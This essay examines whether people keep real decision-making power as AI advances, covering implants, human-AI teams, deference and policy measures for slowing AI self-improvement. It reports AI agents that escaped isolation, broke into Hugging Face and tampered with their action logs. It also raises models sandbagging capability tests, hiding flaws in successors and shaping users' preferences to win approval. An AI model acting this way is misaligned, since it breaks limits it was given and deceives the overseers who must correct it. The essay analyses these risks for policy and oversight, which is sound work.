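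People can learn quickly when the task is simple. One Neuralink participant passed 10 bits per second within a week. An implant that gave people a new sense or a much larger memory would probably take longer to master, because the brain would have to change to use it. AI tutors could help, but people would still need practice and sleep. Growing up is the hardest step to shorten, and nobody has proposed a safe way to reach adulthood in much less than 18 years.

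If an implant connected people to an AI model that kept improving, as advocates hope, they would not need a new implant for every gain. But the person's own brain would not improve with the model. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, makes this point with a theoretical model, which assumes that a person truly consents to a decision only if their own brain does the essential thinking. The brain can process only a limited amount of what the attached machine sends, however powerful the machine becomes, and this limits how much the person can truly consent to. AI that grows exponentially eventually passes that limit. Kitamura suggests raising the limit by adding lab-grown brain tissue, but accepts that enough new tissue might change who the person is.

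## Whether an augmented person would still be the one deciding

Even if a person joined to an AI system can think and act as fast as the most capable machines, the AI may be doing nearly all of the thinking. If the AI works out what to do and the person almost always agrees, the person may have little influence on what happens, even with a formal right to refuse.

### A thousand decisions a day

An investment adviser might use an AI that proposes 1,000 trades a day for her clients. She has time to examine 20, so she picks those at random and lets the rest go through. She corrects 80% of the bad trades she examines and wrongly overrules 5% of the good ones. These rates are invented, but they are generous estimates of her accuracy.

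| AI's accuracy | Bad decisions a day | Bad ones she corrects | Good ones she spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.016 | 1.0 |

At 90% accuracy she does slightly more good than harm, although 98 of the 100 bad decisions never reach her. At 99% she corrects a bad decision about once every six days and spoils a good one almost every day. Above about 94%, she does more harm than good, and her clients would do better if she stopped checking, even though she is as good at her job as before.

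Now suppose a good decision earns her firm $10 and a bad one costs it $100. A rival that lets its AI make 1,000 decisions a day alone, at 90% accuracy, loses $1,000 a day and soon goes out of business. At 99% accuracy, it makes $8,900 a day. An adviser who approves every decision herself can complete only 20 a day, worth at most $200. So firms that require human approval have a competitive advantage only until the AI becomes accurate enough.

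An implant that let her examine decisions ten times as fast would not solve this. She would review 200 a day instead of 20, but with the AI at 99% accuracy, she would also wrongly overrule ten times as many good ones. Better judgement would help more. If she caught 95% of bad decisions and wrongly overruled only 0.5% of good ones, her checks would be worth making until the AI was about 99.5% accurate.

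She could also ask the AI to send her the 20 decisions it was least sure about. If those included half of the bad ones, then at 99% accuracy she would correct four a day and spoil fewer than one good decision. But the AI would choose what she saw, and she would never see the mistakes it was confident about. Random checks are better for noticing a general decline in accuracy. If it fell from 99% to 90%, she would go from correcting about one bad decision a week to more than one a day. But random checks protect poorly against a single disastrous decision, which has only a 2% chance of being among the 20.

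Her best remaining option is to set rules instead of deciding each case. If she tells the AI never to buy tobacco shares, or to take fewer risks for clients near retirement, she settles hundreds of decisions at once. She can therefore still direct the business without controlling individual trades, as long as she understands what her rules lead to.

### Pairs that do worse than the machine alone

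Experiments with real people show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

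The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. The pair beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One of the experiments tested people on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed.

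Most of that AI was much less capable than today's, but the losses also appear in the same team's update, which covers generative AI. There was some reason to think newer systems might make better partners. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the losses disappeared when Vaccaro's team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. For the update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for new experiments and add them as they appear. In the 420 papers included by late October 2026, pairs did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better partner alone.

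Only 171 of the 1,955 results can be used for that second comparison, and they vary widely. The agents also leave out papers that have not passed peer review, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now old. Pairs did better when the person and the AI did different parts of the job, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain this.

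Conversation may also help. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People scored 55.5% alone and about 24 percentage points higher with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, so the pairs beat the model. Even a weak model that scored 39% by itself raised people's scores by about 16 points. People also improved on questions the model could not answer alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers.

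Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice from an AI, with explanations but no chance to reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Being able to argue with the AI seems to matter a great deal. But GPT-4o was only moderately better than the people it worked with, and a person has less to add to a model that gets nearly everything right.

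None of these experiments measured who was really deciding. A person and an AI may do worse together than the AI would alone because the person deliberately overrules it. People accept worse results in other parts of life so that they can choose for themselves, and few would let an algorithm pick their spouse even if it picked better. The adviser's difficulty is that her rivals will not accept worse results to keep making their own choices.

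### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines stronger than themselves. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in the first match of "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a chess program. They drew 3–3. In 2005, two amateurs skilled at running chess software won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of several grandmasters. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and programs, which players call centaurs, outperformed the best humans and the best machines in tournaments between 2005 and 2008.

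The advantage did not last. In a 2017 tournament of this kind, a program working alone came first and the best centaur came third. Shoresh used simulated teams to study why the human contribution is hard to keep. A team that always knew which partner had the better move could in principle gain a lot, but a chess expert could recognise only a small fraction of those cases.

In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may use any software. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Edwards (2023) recounts in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that in 2017 he could still beat strong opponents by finding moves that the programs of the time had missed. After programs based on neural networks arrived, he used them to check his best old games and found serious mistakes in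 almost every game.

The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and only ten wins, all ten against a former champion who died during the event. The ten winners drew all their other games and shared the title.

So many draws suggest that it no longer mattered much which human was playing, though they do not prove that the humans were making their programs worse. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) argues that as machines surpass people, the person's contribution shifts from choosing moves to choosing and tuning the software, or to setting its aims. In a correspondence final, everyone has good software and the same aim, so neither contribution gives a player much advantage.

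### Deference and lost skill

In the adviser example, she catches 80% of the bad decisions she examines. Experiments suggest that many people would catch far fewer. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning problems in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

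*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports that participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Their confidence rose even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Nave distinguishes this from using a calculator, because people who use one still do the reasoning themselves, while his participants adopted the chatbot's decision as their own without noticing that they had let it decide.

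Paying people to be right helps them reject faulty AI advice, but not enough. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment with 450 participants, half of whom received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. This raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. If the adviser caught only 42% of bad decisions, her checks would do more harm than good once the AI passed about 89% accuracy. She might do better, since she is an expert and the participants were not. But another experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), also found that the effect persisted when people were rewarded for accuracy.

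Deferring to a machine that is usually right is often sensible, but over time it can erode the skill a person needs to notice when the machine is wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of mathematics problem on a widely used teaching platform: word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, and interactive graph problems, which they have to work on themselves. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems, though that estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%.

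Rismanchian and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani that supports the explanation. Among about 1,000 students, access to GPT-4 improved practice results by 48% but lowered results on a later exam, taken without GPT-4, by 17%.

Experienced professionals may lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall.

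AI can also make people more capable even after it is switched off, by teaching them, though this is slow. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes how Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas missing from human games from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on their own.

### What people with implants say

Most studies of deference involve a chatbot on a screen, which the user can see is separate from them. An implant might be harder to tell apart from oneself. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that monitored their brain activity and warned them when a seizure was likely. Some felt more in control of their lives and more like themselves. Others found the constant information distressing and felt they had lost control.

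That implant only gave advice. Deep brain stimulation goes further by sending current into the brain, usually to treat movement disorders and sometimes depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a 2016 study by Eran Klein and colleagues, a man who had used a stimulator for depression for seven years said he regretted a remark he had made, but could not tell whether it came from the device, the depression or himself. "It blurs to the point where I'm not sure," he said, "frankly, who I am."

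These are small groups of patients, and their illnesses also affect how much control they feel they have. A deeper problem with such reports is that the feeling of having decided can be wrong. Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven awake patients during surgery. A weak current in one region made patients want to move a hand or their lips. A stronger one made them believe they had moved, though their muscles had not. Stimulating a different region made them move without noticing. So a person whose implant started an action might sincerely report having chosen it.

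### Devices that write to the brain

If the feeling of control is unreliable, accounts of personal autonomy offer other tests, such as Frankfurt's test of whether a person endorses their own desires. One of Mariska Mantione's patients in the Netherlands received a brain stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder and developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose songs had never interested him. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. He was delighted with his new taste, so on Frankfurt's account it was his own. Dworkin would also ask whether the stimulation had caused his delight.

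A harder case is another Dutch patient, whose stimulator relieved severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. Doctors could not find a setting that avoided both conditions. With the stimulator off, he was lucid but confined to bed, and with it on, he could move but was not competent to make his own decisions. His doctors switched it off and asked him whether he wanted to live with it on or off. He chose on, and they admitted him to a psychiatric hospital with it running.

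His decision seems autonomous, because he made it with a clear mind and knew what would follow. His later decisions were less so. The doctors could tell the two apart because they could switch the device off and had a clear idea of what he was like without it. Someone whose implant had been part of their thinking for twenty years might have no earlier self able to judge. Switching it off might leave them confused and unskilled, and their opinion in that state would deserve less weight than the one they held with it on.

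### A supplier who can withdraw the device

NeuroVista, the maker of the epilepsy implant in Gilbert's study, ran out of money, and the participants had to have their devices removed. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2023 that one of them, Rita Leggett, had tried to keep hers and offered with her husband to buy it. She was the last to give hers up. She felt that she and the device had become one, and she grieved for it.

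Leggett passed Frankfurt's test but not Oshana's, because a company had the authority to remove something she regarded as part of herself. Suppliers can also cause harm by leaving a device in place without support. Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retina when it got into financial trouble, which left more than 350 blind people with implants that might be impossible to repair.

An augmented adviser would be more exposed, because her implant would depend on an AI model running on the supplier's computers. The supplier could change the model overnight and make her slightly more cautious or slightly more inclined to favour the supplier's investment funds. She might not notice, since she would be using the altered system to examine her own thoughts. Rules on access to brain data would not prevent this, because the supplier could change the model without reading any new data from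 her brain.

### Wants that come from the AI

The AI could influence what people want even if no supplier meant it to. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side were more likely to argue for that side, and in a later survey their opinions had shifted towards it.

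A system that learns from its user's approval can get more of it by doing what the user wants or by changing the user into someone easier to please. Suppose the adviser's AI is good at picking large companies and poor at picking small ones. If it keeps showing her the large ones in a favourable light, she may come to prefer them, and its approval rating will rise, even if nobody planned this.

A desire can come from outside a person and still be their own, since everyone's desires have outside origins. In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted the way it developed, had they been paying attention to the process. The adviser might accept that the AI had taught her to like large companies by showing her good evidence. She would probably object if she learned that it had hidden the best small ones. Christman's test is useful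 for AI on a screen, because she can check its records or ask a colleague, but less useful for an implant that could also affect whether she objected.

A machine linked to the brain would also have to choose which of its user's thoughts to act on. The Conversation gives the example of someone using such a device while interviewing job candidates. The machine would need to distinguish a considered judgement from a fleeting thought or an unconscious prejudice. Most people would be glad to lose their prejudices, but a machine that sorted their thoughts this way would be doing part of what Frankfurt thought people had to do for themselves.

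### Whether a trusted tool can be part of the person

All this assumes that the person and the machine are separate and that one of them must be in charge. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that assumption in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind even though it is outside his skull.

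Not every tool counts as part of its user's mind. Otto's notebook does because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the entries when he wrote them, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary. A reliable implant could meet the first three conditions better than any notebook. On this view, when an augmented person's implant reaches a decision, the person has reached it, and asking which of them decided makes no more sense than asking whether Inga or her memory knew the address.

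This is a serious reply to Kitamura, whose model simply assumes that consent is valid only if the brain does the processing behind it. If the implant is part of the person, there is no reason to favour the brain over the implant.

However, an AI model differs from Otto's notebook in two ways. It produces conclusions that its user has never considered, whereas the notebook contains only what Otto once believed. Its supplier can also replace it, while only Otto changes the notebook. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments trusted the chatbot readily. That trust brings the chatbot closer to meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions, but it also made participants adopt wrong answers.

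Even if an implant counted as part of someone's mind, that alone would not make the person's decisions autonomous. The craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict is part of his mind, yet it drives him to take a drug he wants to resist. An implant could override a person's wishes as that craving does, or serve them as a good memory does. The extended-mind argument therefore shows only that a decision can be a person's own even if a machine did much of the thinking. Whether a given decision is their own depends on whether they can question and change the machine's part in it.

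The adviser's rules would pass this test if she wrote them, could see how the AI applied them and had to approve any change. An implant that learned her judgement from years of her decisions might also pass. One that came with much better judgement than hers would be harder to regard as her, at least until she learned why it was right.

### Whether people would choose it

Kitamura also models how people might choose between kinds of augmentation as AI improves. He assumes they care about their identity and about giving real consent, and so take only as much augmentation as they need to compete. They begin with none, then add a machine interface, and turn to lab-grown brain tissue only when the interface is no longer enough. Nobody wants the augmentation for its own sake at any stage.

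Survey evidence fits that reluctance. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information faster and more accurately. 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad. About 20% said they would want a chip, and about 60% expected that people would feel pressure to get one if the chips became common.

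Pew did not present the chips as a way to keep up with AI, and the survey came a year before ChatGPT, so people might answer differently now. If most still didn't want an implant but got one to keep their jobs, they would have lost some autonomy while trying to protect it.

### Help that decides for everyone

People who refused augmentation could hope that a superintelligent AI would look after them. In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) objects to this even if everything goes well. He criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal Yudkowsky's institute was then developing. Under this proposal, an AI would work out what humanity would want if people were smarter and agreed with each other more, and then act on it. Cortese argues that people have a deep wish to determine the conditions of their own lives, and that any single agent that decided those conditions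 for them would violate that wish, whatever its motives.

The objection holds even if the AI makes no mistakes. Parents who chose a grown daughter's career and husband would wrong her even if she was happy with both. An AI that correctly predicted what a person would have chosen would not avoid the objection either, because the person would still not have made the choice.

Cortese proposes that nobody should ever be superintelligent compared with anyone else. Before each round of self-improvement, an AI would have to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach and test that it had succeeded. He concedes that people could not change as fast as software without losing the continuity between their past and future selves, so the AI would have to wait for them, perhaps for years in every round. The AI would also design both the treatment and the test. Anyone who refused treatment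 would either hold up everyone else or be left behind, so a plan meant to protect self-determination would put great pressure on people to let a machine alter their brains.

Defenders of a benevolent superintelligence reply that people could choose its help freely and keep the right to withdraw. Someone who gives a lawyer power of attorney keeps their self-determination, because they chose the lawyer, set the limits and can cancel the arrangement. If people asked a superintelligence to run the economy on the same terms, its authority to make decisions would come from them. Refusing them this option would also restrict their choices.

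Whether an augmented person would still be the one deciding depends mostly on whether they keep the right to withdraw. John Stuart Mill thought a free society should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because it would end the liberty that justified letting him choose. The same objection applies to an irrevocable grant of power to an AI.

A right to withdraw can also be of little use. The adviser may dismiss her AI whenever she likes, but she would lose her clients to rivals who kept theirs. The students could stop using ChatGPT, but they would have to learn what they had skipped. Someone who opted out of an economy run by AI would still have to live in it if everyone else had chosen it. A voter on the losing side also has to live under the government the others elected, but gets another chance at the next election.

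The right would also have to be enforceable. A client can take a dishonest lawyer to court, but people could not compel a superintelligence to step down if it were far more capable than they were. They would be relying on its goodwill. Philip Pettit, a philosopher who defines freedom as not being at another's mercy, argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On his view and Oshana's, people would keep their self-determination only if something other than the AI's kindness guaranteed that it would stop when they told it to. On Frankfurt's view, it could be enough for them to keep endorsing the arrangement, provided the endorsement was their own.

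## Points at which AI self-improvement could be slowed or stopped

People can stop an AI only if someone keeps the means to do so, and those means weaken as AI takes over the research that produces better AI. An intervention point is a stage at which an identifiable actor can still slow, steer or stop AI self-improvement. These points would disappear at different times. Inspectors can learn a great deal by talking to researchers while people still do much of the research, but there may be nobody who can explain it once AI systems take over. Chips and data centres are easier to track, so a government might still be able to find them and cut their power long after people had stopped understanding the research.

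Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the broadest set of proposals in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*, so the proposals do not commit their employers.

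Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare now because a fast acceleration would leave little time later. They rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the returns to software research, a ratio that has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, and software efficiency at first doubled every four and a half months, roughly as it does now, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

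These estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, and a value below 1 would mean that progress slows down instead. The calculation also leaves out shortages of chips and data, and it assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the research done, which Jones's growth equation rules out. Without that assumption, the same returns would give about 23 months. In either case, a government that began drafting a law when the acceleration started might finish too late.

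The table lists the intervention points roughly in the order they would stop being available. Governments would need to start work on them in closer to the reverse order, because a company can give an evaluator access within weeks, while a treaty can take years.

| Intervention point | Who can act | What would trigger action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated research | Companies, legislatures | A fixed date, or a serious incident | Partly voluntary |
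| Evaluators inside companies | Companies, regulators | A broken commitment or an incident | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Agreed thresholds | Companies, regulators | A measured level of capability or speed | Companies set their own |
| Safety conditions | Regulators, licensed testers | The start of training or internal use | Proposed as law |
| Limit on capability growth | Regulators | Test scores that rise too fast | Proposed |
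| Waiting period | Companies, regulators | A more capable new model | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 proposed as law |
| Isolated research | Companies, regulators | Use of a system that might escape or attract thieves | Some voluntary steps |
| Stopping experiments | Companies, data-centre operators, governments | An incident or a failed test | Companies have paused some work voluntarily |
| Verified agreements | Governments | Evidence of a violation | Proposed |
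| Control of chips | Governments, chip makers | A sale, or an unregistered cluster | Export controls in force; wider limits proposed |
| Deterrence | Governments | A rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead | Proposed |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary too. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

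### While people still do much of the research

Companies could automate most of their research before anyone outside noticed, so Chan and colleagues propose standard reports to governments and independent auditors. These would cover the share of research that AI contributes, how fast algorithms are improving, and how spending is split between staff, experiments and AI researchers. They would also cover how long training runs and experiments take, because a steady fall in those times would be an early sign that generation times were shrinking.

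California, New York and the EU already have reporting rules for advanced AI, but Chan and colleagues find that these rules either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which figures to report. Some companies publish figures anyway and choose their own measures.

Reporting would cost little money, but a regulator would have to keep the figures secure because they would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. A measure can also stop being informative. For example, AI already writes more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, so that share can't rise much further however fast the research goes. Regulators would have reason to worry if auditors calculated different figures from the raw data than the company had reported, or if its models improved much faster than regulators would expect from its reports.

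Evaluators who work inside a company can check such figures directly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to allowing such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, each with an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

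Evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, so the companies can ask them to leave. Banks and American nuclear plants cannot do this to their supervisors and resident inspectors, who work for the state. AI evaluators may soften a report to protect their access, or spend so long among the staff that they come to share the company's view of what is normal. The arrangement would not be working if outsiders kept learning of serious incidents from leaks instead of from the evaluators.

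The evaluators would also need to decide which incidents deserve attention. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real harm. A regulator that received all of them would learn little unless someone had sorted them by severity.

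An agreed threshold is meant to settle in advance what should happen when evaluators give a warning. Anthropic has one for AI that dramatically speeds up its research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company now says it has reached this threshold. Weeks later Anthropic announced new precautions, including moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, but it chose these itself and could have chosen to do less.

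Companies would have less discretion if a threshold specified in advance what they must do on reaching it. The drawback is that a company might have to stop because of a misleading test. The threshold would have failed if companies redefined it shortly before reaching it, or crossed it and carried on much as before.

In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

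### Conditions for carrying on

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its main requirements. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block internal training as well as public release.

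Legal power over internal training matters because a company can use a model to develop its successor weeks before selling it. A law that applied only at release might stop the public from using a dangerous model while the company went on using it for research.

Chan and colleagues suggest similar conditions, such as reliable monitoring of automated research, and would also consider requiring that a wider range of people have a say. Each review would delay useful products along with risky ones.

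The testers might also pass a dangerous system. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A system capable of that might also tamper with a safety test. Testers could look for this by comparing how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary work, but a model that behaved well in both could still be waiting for a better opportunity.

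No one yet knows what evidence would be enough to show that people could control superintelligence. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people do so. A regulator could require good evidence about today's systems, but it could not write a test for superintelligence that experts would trust.

Another option is to limit how much capability may grow in a given period. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the Chan paper, calls this a speed limit. A regulator might, for instance, let a company's score on a general capability index rise by ten points a year. A company could use its whole yearly allowance on a single model, so the regulator would also need to limit how much each new model improves on the last, to let people learn from weaker systems first.

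The limit would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and it would work only as well as the index measured models' abilities. A company could train its models to do slightly worse on the official tests, or focus on abilities those tests didn't cover. If models repeatedly did much better on new tests than on the official ones, the regulator could no longer rely on the limit.

### A wait between one model and the next

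Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model helps build the next one. This would restrict the feedback loop directly. A regulator could apply it without an agreed scale of capability, as long as everyone agreed on which models were significantly better.

Suppose an AI company has a six-month cycle and each cycle improves its systems by 10%, as in the earlier comparison with implants. Adding a 90-day wait to each cycle would cut the number of cycles in a decade from 20 to about 13, if all work on the next system stopped during the wait.

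| Wait in each cycle | Cycles in ten years | Improvement in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6.7-fold |
| 14 days | 18.6 | 5.9-fold |
| 60 days | 15.1 | 4.2-fold |
| 90 days | 13.4 | 3.6-fold |

On these assumptions, the company would need about 15 years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in ten. People with implants would still fall behind. To match the AI over a decade, each five-year implant cycle would have to multiply their abilities by 1.9, rather than the 2.6 needed without the slowdown.

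The wait would matter more if cycles became very short. A company with a one-week cycle could complete more than 500 cycles in a decade, but adding a 90-day wait to each would limit it to fewer than 40. A compulsory wait would also set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's reasoning would rule out an asymptote for as long as companies obeyed it. But it would not limit the gain from each cycle. If every new system were twice as capable as the last, 13 cycles would still produce a system more than 8,000 times as capable as the first.

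Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers would keep working on the next system during the wait, using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. When they tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These figures depend on the forecasting model, and the delays would be longer if each AI system were far better than its predecessor. Both are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

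The better argument for waiting before using a new model in capabilities research is that testers could examine it before it influenced its successor, which is the best time to find that a model is misaligned. Anthropic's rule also lets staff use the new model for safety and security work straight away, so for a short time those fields have a better research assistant than capabilities research does.

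Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, an experiment it may extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and points to pressure from investors. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Even if six more generations separated today's systems from the dangerous ones, 14-day waits would total only twelve weeks.

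Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone may lose its lead, whereas a wait required by law would delay all the companies without changing their order much.

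A company could evade a legally required wait by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last. It could also describe capabilities research as safety research, or train an old model on the new model's answers and have the old one do the research. Evaluators with access to computing records could check which model had done which work. They should be suspicious if an old model suddenly became much better at research during a wait.

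### Isolated research and the power to stop it

Some experiments may be too risky to run on a computer with any route to the internet. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require air-gapped networks for certain tests and uses of AI systems that do research. These networks have no connection to outside systems, which would make it harder for an AI to escape and for a spy to steal its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy.

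Keeping the AI on an isolated network would slow research, since it could not look anything up online or use outside software unless a person brought it in. Stronger isolation would not remove every risk, because the research is meant to produce code and models for use elsewhere. If a misaligned system had hidden a flaw in its successor, staff would carry the flaw out when they moved the successor off the network.

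Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. Parekh reports that the company has also fixed over 18,000 security flaws, many of which its own models found. These fixes improve security, but they also show how many weaknesses a leading company had. Unexplained network traffic or missing records would suggest that isolation had failed, though a capable system might hide both.

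Theft would make most of the other measures much less useful, so security has to come before most efforts to slow down. Christiano argues that companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. If China stole a powerful system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, he says, American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

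If a problem appeared anyway, someone would need to stop the work quickly. Companies can already do this, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. Chan and colleagues also want governments, AI companies and data-centre operators to prepare to pause particular AI research jobs. Pausing individual jobs would do much less damage than cutting power to a whole data centre, which might also host a hospital's records.

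An operator may be unable to tell a dangerous experiment from any other customer's work, so a targeted stop would depend on the company to identify it. The people in charge might also hesitate, as the committee does in *AI 2027*, because a needless stop could delay work by months. Drills would help with both problems. If a company could not halt a chosen job within an hour or find every copy of the system in a drill, it is unlikely to manage in an emergency.

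### A halt instead of a speed limit

Yudkowsky and Soares think that all these measures would only slow companies on their way to a disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for an international halt to developing more powerful AI. They suggest it might be illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more powerful and efficient AI methods.

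Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not passed. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics say the list of traits is broad enough to cover existing products. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

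Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that companies should pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the project would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

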